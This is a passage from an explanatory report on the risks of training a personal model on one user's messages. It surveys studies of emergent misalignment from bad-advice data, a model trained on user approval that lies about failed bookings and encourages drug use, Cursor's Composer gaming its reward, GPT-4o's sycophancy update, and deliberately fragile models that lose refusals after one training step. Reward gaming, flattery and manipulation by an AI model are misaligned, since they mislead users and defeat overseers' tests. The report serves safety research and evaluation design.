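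A later result makes the educational control less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data. The model gave misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

### Bad advice does more damage than bad code

Edward Turner and colleagues produced a stronger effect in 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Some models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. The team also tested models with as few as half a billion weights and adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix, and the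 results show that using a small model or adapter does not guarantee safety.

Insecure code has much less effect on most open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Craig Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models when they used code, but in all 12 when they used reckless medical advice. Their test questions cover safety and harm, topics close to the medical data. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the 12 models fine-tuned on medical advice got worse.

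*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares several training topics. Kaplan reports that bad medical advice and risky financial advice ranked among the most harmful across six models. In one pair of runs on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 4.0% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 29.2% were misaligned after training on subtly wrong professional advice.

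Their extreme sports test is especially relevant to training a personal model because it paired the same questions with either dangerous or sensible answers. After training on the dangerous answers, the four models gave misaligned responses 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, compared with at most 0.46% after training on the sensible ones. Each run used only 1,000 examples, about as many as the plumber's phone would collect in 33 days.

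Bad advice on subjects less serious than medicine can have the same effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education made a model with 7 billion weights give misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The format of the data may be part of the reason. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of training prompts, but not their content, can greatly change the strength of the effect. A phone that learns from incoming questions and its owner's replies has data in much the same format as the advice datasets.

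### Some models barely change

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They express each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The change is measured as a share of the largest possible increase, so if a model deceives in 10% of tests before training and 28% after, the change is 0.18/0.90, or 0.20. The average over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights, 0.217 for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 with 27 billion. Qwen3.8 may have changed so little because of its unusual design, which meant the adapters left part of the network untouched.

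This study found no clear link between model size and vulnerability, but Schreiber and Goldstein, who tested models with up to 671 billion weights, found that larger ones were more vulnerable. The Gemma result suggests that a phone vendor shouldn't assume a small model is safe, although that model also lost some general ability, which could explain part of its score.

The eight questions from the original experiment can miss much of how training changes a model. In this study, the model trained on insecure code scored zero on them, yet its discrimination score rose by 0.18 on the new scale. Training on sycophantic answers caused more than twice the overall change that training on wrong financial advice did, but led to a slightly lower score on the original questions.

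### A villain in the training text, or a loss of good behaviour?

One explanation is that the model already contains the bad character. Its original training text includes novels, arguments and rants, so it has learned to imitate many kinds of people. When it is fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, it could learn each wrong answer separately, or it could reduce its loss on all of them at once by writing more like someone who gives bad advice. That person would probably have bad opinions on other subjects too.

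Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. Then they tested each by adding its direction v, multiplied by some strength s, to the model's activations x:

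x′ = x + sv

Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to measure a model's character. Each vector is a direction for one trait, such as malice. Researchers find it by comparing the model's average activations with and without the trait, much as they find the safety direction described earlier. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a direction and how strongly the model then shows the trait. Chen's team also proposed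 checking training data against these vectors before using it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts forward the rival explanation that narrow training wears away the good behaviour the developer added. Two findings fit this explanation well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the best-behaved models deteriorated most, though these models could just have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless maths problems and bad medical advice moved the activations of Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction, with the medical advice moving them further.

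Other results are harder to explain as erosion. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. It had still learned to be helpful, though, so it had some good behaviour to lose. Stronger evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models that behaved perfectly on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt resembled the bad training data. If the good behaviour had simply worn away, the problem should have shown up more widely.

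The idea of a stored character explains more of this evidence, but Domingues and colleagues still call the question contested. Both explanations may be partly right, since making a villain more likely also makes the helpful assistant less likely. If erosion is the main cause, replaying safety examples during the nightly update should help regardless of what the user writes. If a stored character is the cause, the update also needs to account for the kind of messages the user writes.

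### How much bad data does it take?

Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers to new medical questions. It also shows how much less often they turned down chances to gain resources or influence for themselves than a model trained only on correct advice did. Kaplan switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning because reasoning can hide the change.

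| Harmful share of training data | Qwen3.5, 9 billion weights: harmful medical answers | Qwen3.5: fall in declining self-interest | Llama 3.1, 8 billion: harmful medical answers | Llama 3.1: fall in declining self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 25% | 8% | 4.7 points | not tested | not tested |
| 50% | 25% | 15.0 points | not tested | not tested |
| 75% | 42% | 30.4 points | 26% | 18.6 points |
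| 90% | 51% | 36.1 points | 40% | 26.5 points |
| 100% | 54% | 42.9 points | 53% | 30.6 points |

The fall of 4.7 points at 25% is too small for this test to detect reliably. Wang and colleagues found similarly that mild misalignment appeared in GPT-4o once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while with code it took 75%. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, before a problem showed in any test answer.

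Mixing ordinary conversation into the training data helps limit misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed it with bad advice to train six small models, and only one became significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. However, the added conversation can hide the problem instead of removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, 22.3% were misaligned.

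Later training on good data can also reduce misalignment without fully removing it. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment on their usual questions with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 harmless conversations and could still bring the misalignment back with a prompt that resembled code.

This is a problem for phones because the owner's prompts will closely resemble the training prompts, so nearly every request for a draft would contain the cue. An acceptance test should therefore use the phone's real prompts as well as general questions.

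Stopping training early is another possible remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models affected by insecure code had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task. Nightly retraining also makes early stopping difficult, since the phone keeps training on habits the adapter learned months ago.

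### What could one person's messages do?

The next two cases are inferences, not experimental results. Suppose a man believes that fasting can replace insulin and often says so to friends with diabetes. When his phone drafts a sensible reply, he deletes it and writes his own. This creates a training example that pairs a health question with a harmful answer, much like the data in the medical experiments. After training on enough of these examples, the model might also give reckless advice about money, or give reckless advice to a grandchild who borrows the phone. The man's sincerity may not prevent this, because *Knowingly Wrong* argues that training a model against its own beliefs can cause misalignment, and the base model has presumably learned that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin.

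Or suppose a woman sends cruel messages to her former husband every evening. Her messages may resemble the text that activates the toxic persona feature, so training on them could make the model hostile to other people too. The change might be strongest when the model drafts other messages, since Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task.

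The way a phone selects training examples could make both cases worse. If the man sends thirty messages a day and three contain dangerous advice, 10% of his messages are harmful. But he rewrites only ten of the model's drafts, including those three, and accepts the rest. If the phone trained only on the edited replies, to keep the model from learning from its own writing, 30% of the training examples would be harmful.

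This seems unlikely to happen often. Most people's messages contain little harmful advice, and training on the sensible sports answers caused almost no misalignment. Odd text from a personal assistant also has an innocent explanation, because the assistant is drafting in someone else's name. An instruction saying so might work like the educational framing, though it might also become a cue for bad behaviour.

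The evidence closest to training on a user's own text comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, some of which were insecure or wrong. As long as the models stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. When training made them incoherent, misalignment rose, and harmless human data led to nearly as much of it as faulty data.

They also found a risk for users who write nothing harmful. Before fine-tuning, the version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to people who asked for help with ordinary problems. About 7% of its test answers were misaligned, and fine-tuning on harmless human writing raised the rate to as much as three times that level, mostly by making existing faults more common. A vendor therefore needs to look for rare faults in the base model before millions of phones fine-tune it.

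## Does learning to please one user make a model flatter or manipulate?

Training a model to win its user's approval can make it flatter that user. In simulations, such training has also taught models to lie about failed bookings and to encourage drug use. Studies of real chatbot users have found milder effects. None of the studies cited here trained an adapter on one real person's approval, so it is unknown how large the risk is on a phone.

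The mildest form of this problem is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or praises the user when it should correct them. A manipulative model goes further and steers what the user believes or does in ways that earn it better ratings.

### How approval turns into flattery

Some kinds of personal training don't reward approval. When the plumber rewrites a draft, the phone learns to predict her wording, which doesn't particularly encourage flattery. But a thumbs-up shows only that she liked an answer, and training on it makes similar answers more likely, whether or not they were good for her. Training on drafts she sends unchanged has a similar effect, as described earlier.

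Suppose she often asks the model whether her quotes are fair. At first, 10% of its answers flatter her and 90% are honest. She approves 80% of the flattering answers and 60% of the honest ones. If the phone trains only on approved answers, and the model learns to reproduce that mix, the new share of flattering answers is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. After ten rounds, about two-thirds of the answers would be flattering, even though the user approves most of the honest ones.

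Whether learning to please one user makes a model flatter or manipulate depends on whether people prefer agreement, and on average they prefer it only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third. Much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

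Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are an exception to the average. When users made such claims, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models, but −2.3 points in the third dataset, whose annotators came from five countries. The Chatbot Arena voters are probably more like a phone's owner, because they rate answers in their own conversations. People may therefore reward agreement most when they are wrong about a moral or personal matter in their own lives.

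In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

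### The first direct experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) seem to have run the first direct experiment on this problem, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and used other language models to simulate users, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made the liked answers more likely and the disliked ones less likely, and the next round used new conversations.

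The researchers tried four situations:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them, and sometimes explained how to go about it.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
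- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

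In a second, more realistic version of the therapy chats, only a small share of users rewarded encouragement to take drugs. The others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background that described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and those in the second as independent. Even when the first group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. The results also held when the background didn't call anyone gullible.

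A per-user adapter gets all its feedback from one person, so if that person rewards flattery, all the training data will favor flattery. The adapter wouldn't need to learn which users are easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues expect per-user adapters to make the problem worse, though they didn't test any.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm in the therapy chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. A much smaller proportion preserved most refusals in the replay experiments described earlier, but the users' data in those experiments was harmless, whereas the feedback in the therapy chats rewarded harmful answers in every round.

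The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the model switched from lying about bookings to another kind of manipulation, nudging users not to book, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political chats, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed the filter.

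Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the manipulative models. Adding safety data could improve a model's test scores without fixing its behaviour. When the researchers let one of the models reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning might not expose the problem either.

The experiment shows what training on user approval does to a model when some users reward harm. The researchers designed the simulated users to give that feedback, so the results can't show how many real people would.

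### What happened with real users

Meta has tested approval training on real users. Users of its chatbot can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one model to predict these hearts. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Three versions placed different emphasis on the hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

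| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model became more cheerful, but it also learned to get hearts by saying goodbye, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. In one exchange, it kept saying goodbye while the user typed gibberish. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

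Safety scores fell too. The heart predictor sometimes gave proper refusals low scores, because users rarely like them, and it was bad at telling true answers from false ones. Helpfulness dropped by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' description of helpfulness and safety as largely maintained.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't measure how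 much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A phone could likewise accept a flattering adapter if its acceptance test measured how often the owner approved the new adapter's answers, because flattery would improve the score.

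Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, more often than every night. It can release a new version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before release. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

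Composer also found ways to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model sent an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

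Cursor's published figures for an earlier model, Tab, are more encouraging. Tab suggests code as people type, and a new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with gaming the reward, because they are trying to get something done. This is a good argument for code, where a bad edit often causes a visible failure, but a much weaker one for flattery, which the user may enjoy and never complain about. Cursor also tracks a model shared by many users. If one person's private adapter stopped raising difficult subjects, no company chart would show it.

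### When the personal data is in the prompt

Personal information can also increase sycophancy without any training. The next three studies put personal data in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so their results apply directly to retrieval and only indirectly to adapters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

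The increase shrank to 2.42 points when about 32,000 tokens of conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message. An adapter affects every request, however long the conversation, so its effect might not fade like this. But nobody has tested that, and an adapter trained on edited drafts may learn little about its owner's opinions.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found much larger changes. They compared 13 models' answers without any personal data to their answers when given a detailed user profile and related past conversations. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

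| Behaviour | No personal data | Profile and past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 |
| Mentioning options useful to that user | 81 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 25 |

The middle row describes a problem that is harder to notice than flattery. If the plumber asked how to find more work, the model might leave out options that would suit her because they don't fit a stereotype of plumbers. In the study, the omissions varied with attributes such as age, gender and physical health.

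The last row isn't comparable with the 6.97-point increase in Meta's study, which counted failures to challenge a claim that needed challenging. For the last row, an AI judge also lowered the score when an answer moved towards the user's preferences, which can include harmless tailoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may be welcome. But when they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of answers switched sides, which is a bad sign if the user wanted a neutral opinion.

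They also asked models to consider, before answering, whether the personal data was needed. The instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped less with sycophancy, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance score rose only from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 without personal data.

The third study, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), tested six models with different memory systems on 1,700 questions based on 20 people's long conversations. The questions covered sycophancy, irrelevant personal references and repetition. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, relative to the same model without it. The models gave each token of retrieved memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the user's question.

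Simple retrieval usually did less damage than systems that summarised the user's history. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, the score for resisting false factual claims fell from 91.6 to 56.9 with simple retrieval and to 40.8 with one of the summarising systems. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* found roughly the opposite pattern for refusals, which abstract memories weakened least. An on-device model that uses stored summaries instead of old messages might therefore refuse dangerous requests more reliably but flatter its user more.

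Two other experiments did change the weights, though neither used one person's data. The more worrying result comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which reports that fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 7.60 points on ordinary questions and by 10.98 points when the user stated a belief.

The other comes from Meta's study, which trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights, about the size of models that run on phones. An AI judge rewarded some versions for answers that showed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and others for answers that showed the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the versions rewarded for supportiveness and similar values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those rewarded for the opposites. The gap of 2.95 points is small, and the researchers had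 picked values likely to produce a gap. But it was only 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

### Whom should a personal model serve?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is a reason to let people adapt a model, but it doesn't settle how far they should be able to change it.

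Gwern Branwen, founder of the start-up Guardian Angel Intelligence, wants the model to serve one person almost without limits. *Guardian Angels* argues that ordinary chatbots serve their owners, who have an incentive to sell advertising and subscriptions and eventually to replace the user's labour. Branwen would instead train a model continually on one person, the "principal", until it could act on that person's values and preferences. Branwen thinks the developer shouldn't add values of its own.

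Branwen's answer to drift is for the model to ask the principal whenever it is unsure what they want, then train on the answer so that it won't make the same mistake again. The model's values can change, as long as they change slowly enough that the difference doesn't matter much within a human lifetime.

Parts of this design should reduce flattery. The model learns to predict what the principal would say, and Branwen treats time spent using it as a drawback, not a sign of success. But the essay also proposes judging the model by how often the principal endorses its output and how little they edit its drafts. Those are approval signals, with the same weakness as a thumbs-up. If months of agreeable answers have changed the principal's opinions, their replies to the model's questions will also confirm the drift instead of correcting it.

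Branwen doesn't want these models to run on the user's own hardware. People dislike maintaining servers, relatives or thieves can get at a home computer, and homes have limited power and unreliable internet connections. Branwen prefers dedicated, tamper-proof cloud servers that the user can verify by attestation, and expects a system to cost more than $1,000 a month at first. Most of these objections apply better to a home server than to a phone, which the vendor maintains. The stronger objection to a phone is that it can't hold the large model Branwen considers necessary.

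The opposing view is that every personal model should keep some shared limits, whatever its user rewards. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Kirk and others on the benefits of personalisation, such as greater user satisfaction, and its risks, such as echo chambers. Williams and colleagues add that an extreme personal echo chamber can look just like a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Here the cue is the user's profile, and a person could train such behaviour into a model on purpose or by accident.

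The case for limits is strongest when other people bear the harm. The man in the previous section who tells diabetic friends to fast instead of taking insulin would get a model that writes his advice more persuasively, and his friends never agreed to that. Branwen writes that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem, but a developer that sells the training system and knows about this risk can reasonably refuse to let personal data override a few rules.

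Harm to the user is a harder problem, because people often want incompatible things. A man trying to stop gambling might ask the model at one in the morning whether another bet is reasonable, give a high rating to a yes, and wish by breakfast that the model had talked him out of it. Training on his ratings would make the model more likely to say yes again. A model that faithfully copied his values might discourage the bet instead, and Branwen says that a personal model should help people develop their ideals.

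Sharma and colleagues partly support both sides. They define values as deeper principles, not passing preferences, which counts against training on momentary approval. But they warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own takes away some of the user's control, even if its intentions are good. Some Claude users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying the words didn't feel like their own. A model trained on the user's own writing might have done better.

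Asking the user whether a model's answers are right fails most clearly when the model has helped distort the user's beliefs. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people who told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, while it kept affirming their interpretation. In the Claude conversations, most users who acted on false beliefs the model had validated still held those beliefs afterwards. If a personal model asked such a user, the user would say its answers were right, and the next night's training would reinforce those answers.

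A reasonable approach would let the user's data shape tone, format, taste and priorities, but not factual claims or rules that protect other people. Users could also set limits in advance, such as "don't encourage me to gamble", that later ratings couldn't remove. The phone could ignore thumbs-up ratings, especially on advice about the user's own life. The plumber would still get her two-line replies, and the model could still tell her when a quote was too high.

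## Can an update be checked if nobody else may see the data?

An update can largely be checked without anyone else seeing the data. The phone can test each new adapter on questions the vendor supplied, and the vendor can collect the scores without collecting anyone's messages. But detecting a modest loss of safety takes hundreds of questions, and a pass covers only the adapter tested. Researchers have a method that guarantees the results of future updates, but so far they have applied it only to small networks and single layers.

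### What the phone should test

The acceptance test would run after training, before the owner wakes up. The vendor ships a fixed set of questions: harmful requests that the model should refuse, harmless ones that it should answer, and problems that check basic skills, such as adding up an invoice. The phone tests both the old adapter and the new one on these questions, in the same prompt format it uses for the owner's requests. It switches to the new adapter only if that adapter passes every part, and it keeps the old one in storage.

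The test questions must stay out of the training data. If the phone also used them as replay examples, the adapter could memorise refusals to those questions and pass the test while answering other harmful requests.

The gates that developers have described so far, including asaptf's, test only usefulness. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues at Google, 2019) proposed one for the Gboard keyboard. Each phone would train a personal copy of the next-word model on the older 80% of its stored typing, test it on the newest 20%, and accept or reject it. A model whose adapter had removed most of its refusals could pass either this test or asaptf's.

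Before asaptf's software loads a stored adapter, it checks the file's digital fingerprint. Because an adapter depends on its base model, the phone may have to keep the old base model too. A rollback doesn't change the training data, so if the plumber used a faulty adapter for a week, the phone should exclude the drafts she accepted that week from later training.

### How many questions are enough?

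Suppose the old adapter refuses 98% of harmful requests and the new one refuses 95%. That is a serious change, from 2 failures per hundred to 5, but chance could easily hide it in a short test. A standard formula gives the number of questions each version must answer:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.03² ≈ 585

The 0.03 is the fall in score to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores.

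Testing both versions takes 1,170 answers in total, which at five seconds each is over an hour and a half, much longer than the plumber's eleven minutes of training. The phone could halve the time by reusing the old adapter's answers, saved from the night it passed. It could also stop each answer early, since a refusal usually begins in the first few words.

Asking both versions the same questions also helps. Some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others, and this difference matters less when each question is compared with itself. Suppose the new adapter answers 3.5% of requests that the old one refused, and refuses 0.5% that the old one answered. Refusals still fall by 3 points, but only those 4% of questions add to the variation:

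n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.035 + 0.005 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 341

If the phone tests its model every night at the 5% level, it will raise a false alarm about 18 times a year on average, even if the model never changes. With separate tests for five behaviours, it would average 91 false alarms a year, and its owner would soon ignore them. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 5% requires stronger evidence each night, which raises the number of questions needed from 585 to about 1,600.

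*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows checking after every question. The software starts with a stake of 1, bets that the two versions of the model behave differently, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the versions behave the same, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 and causes a false alarm is at most one in 20.

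For example, the stake could grow by 40% whenever only the new adapter answers a harmful request, shrink by 40% whenever only the old one does, and otherwise stay the same. Nine questions of the first kind and none of the second would multiply the stake by about 20.7 (1.4⁹), enough to trigger the alarm. In the actual method, a small neural network learns how to bet from earlier answers, and a tolerance setting allows for changes too small to matter.

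The researchers tried this on models whose safety training they had deliberately damaged. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least-changed versions almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. A phone could in principle carry its stake over from night to night, so that a single 5% limit on false alarms covered the whole year. However, the experiments compared fixed pairs of models, not a model that changed every night.

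### Testing the test

Kaplan argues that a drift test needs calibrating like a laboratory scale. In the null test, one model answers the same questions twice, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions of the models, the self-interest test wrongly showed a difference in two cases, the test for accepting human oversight in one, and the harmful-request test in none. A 5% error rate would produce about two such errors per test. A phone could run the same check by testing its current adapter against itself.

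Kaplan then trained the models on data containing known proportions of harmful medical advice. As described earlier, both got worse as the proportion rose, but those Qwen results came from tests with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the tests showed little of the damage. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's score for declining self-interested options was only 1.2 points below that of a model trained on correct advice, which is within the noise, compared with 30.4 points below with reasoning off. A clear fall, of 8.7 points, appeared only at 90% harmful data.

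The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was as well behaved as its answers. In a separate run, even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, reduced the fall at 75% from 20.9 points to 4.7. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaved when it answered directly.

A phone app may well turn reasoning off to save time and battery, and asaptf's library has a setting for that. An adapter tested only with reasoning on could pass and then misbehave in everyday use, so the phone should test it with reasoning on and off.

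Kaplan's other results show why short tests and single scores can mislead. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest fall the test could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points. Rewording questions helps less than adding new ones, because a model tends to answer all versions alike. In a preliminary run, the average over seven behaviours fell by only 2.6 points, also within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. The phone should report each behaviour separately, even though this raises the chance of a false alarm.

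### Why tonight's pass doesn't cover tomorrow

Two models can give the same output for every input and still change very differently under the same training. For example, suppose two tiny networks each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. The weights are 1 and 1 in model A, and 10 and 0.1 in model B, so both models return any input unchanged.

Now train each for one step towards an output of 2, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error times the other weight:

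Model A: (1 + 0.01) × (1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.02

Model B: (10 + 0.001) × (0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 2.00

Model A has barely moved, while model B has moved the whole way. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, extend this idea to large networks. They prove that someone could rearrange a network's weights, without changing any of its answers, so that one training step on harmless data makes it give a chosen forbidden answer. Since the two networks answer identically before the update, questioning them cannot show which will stay safe after it. They also prove that larger networks can hide more of this behaviour.

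To see whether real language models could behave like this, they trained some to be fragile, using a loss with two parts:

total loss = loss on good answers now + loss on bad answers after one step on harmless examples

The first part keeps the model well behaved under testing. The second rewards it for misbehaving after a single training step on 32 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers then trained the ordinary and fragile models for one step on data they hadn't used to build either model. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests.

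| Model | Before the step | After new Alpaca examples | After Dolly | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.2 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

The fragile Mistral model had been sabotaged, but before the update it looked safer than the original, so a developer choosing by test score would have picked it.

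Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. In their tests, an ordinary Llama model stayed stable and an ordinary Mistral model lost less than seven points. The construction also failed when they made the training step ten times smaller. For a phone, the realistic danger is a base model that someone has tampered with, such as one downloaded from an unknown source. Ordinary models lose safety more slowly, over many steps, as earlier sections describe.

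Acceptance tests are still useful despite the theorem, because a phone that tests the finished adapter every night is testing the weights it will use. But a vendor can't test the base model once and assume that it will stay safe after personal training. Before release, the vendor should also fine-tune the base model on many different sample histories and test the results. Even that could miss a trigger, since the fragile models mostly stayed safe after a training step on maths.

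### Certifying the weights in advance

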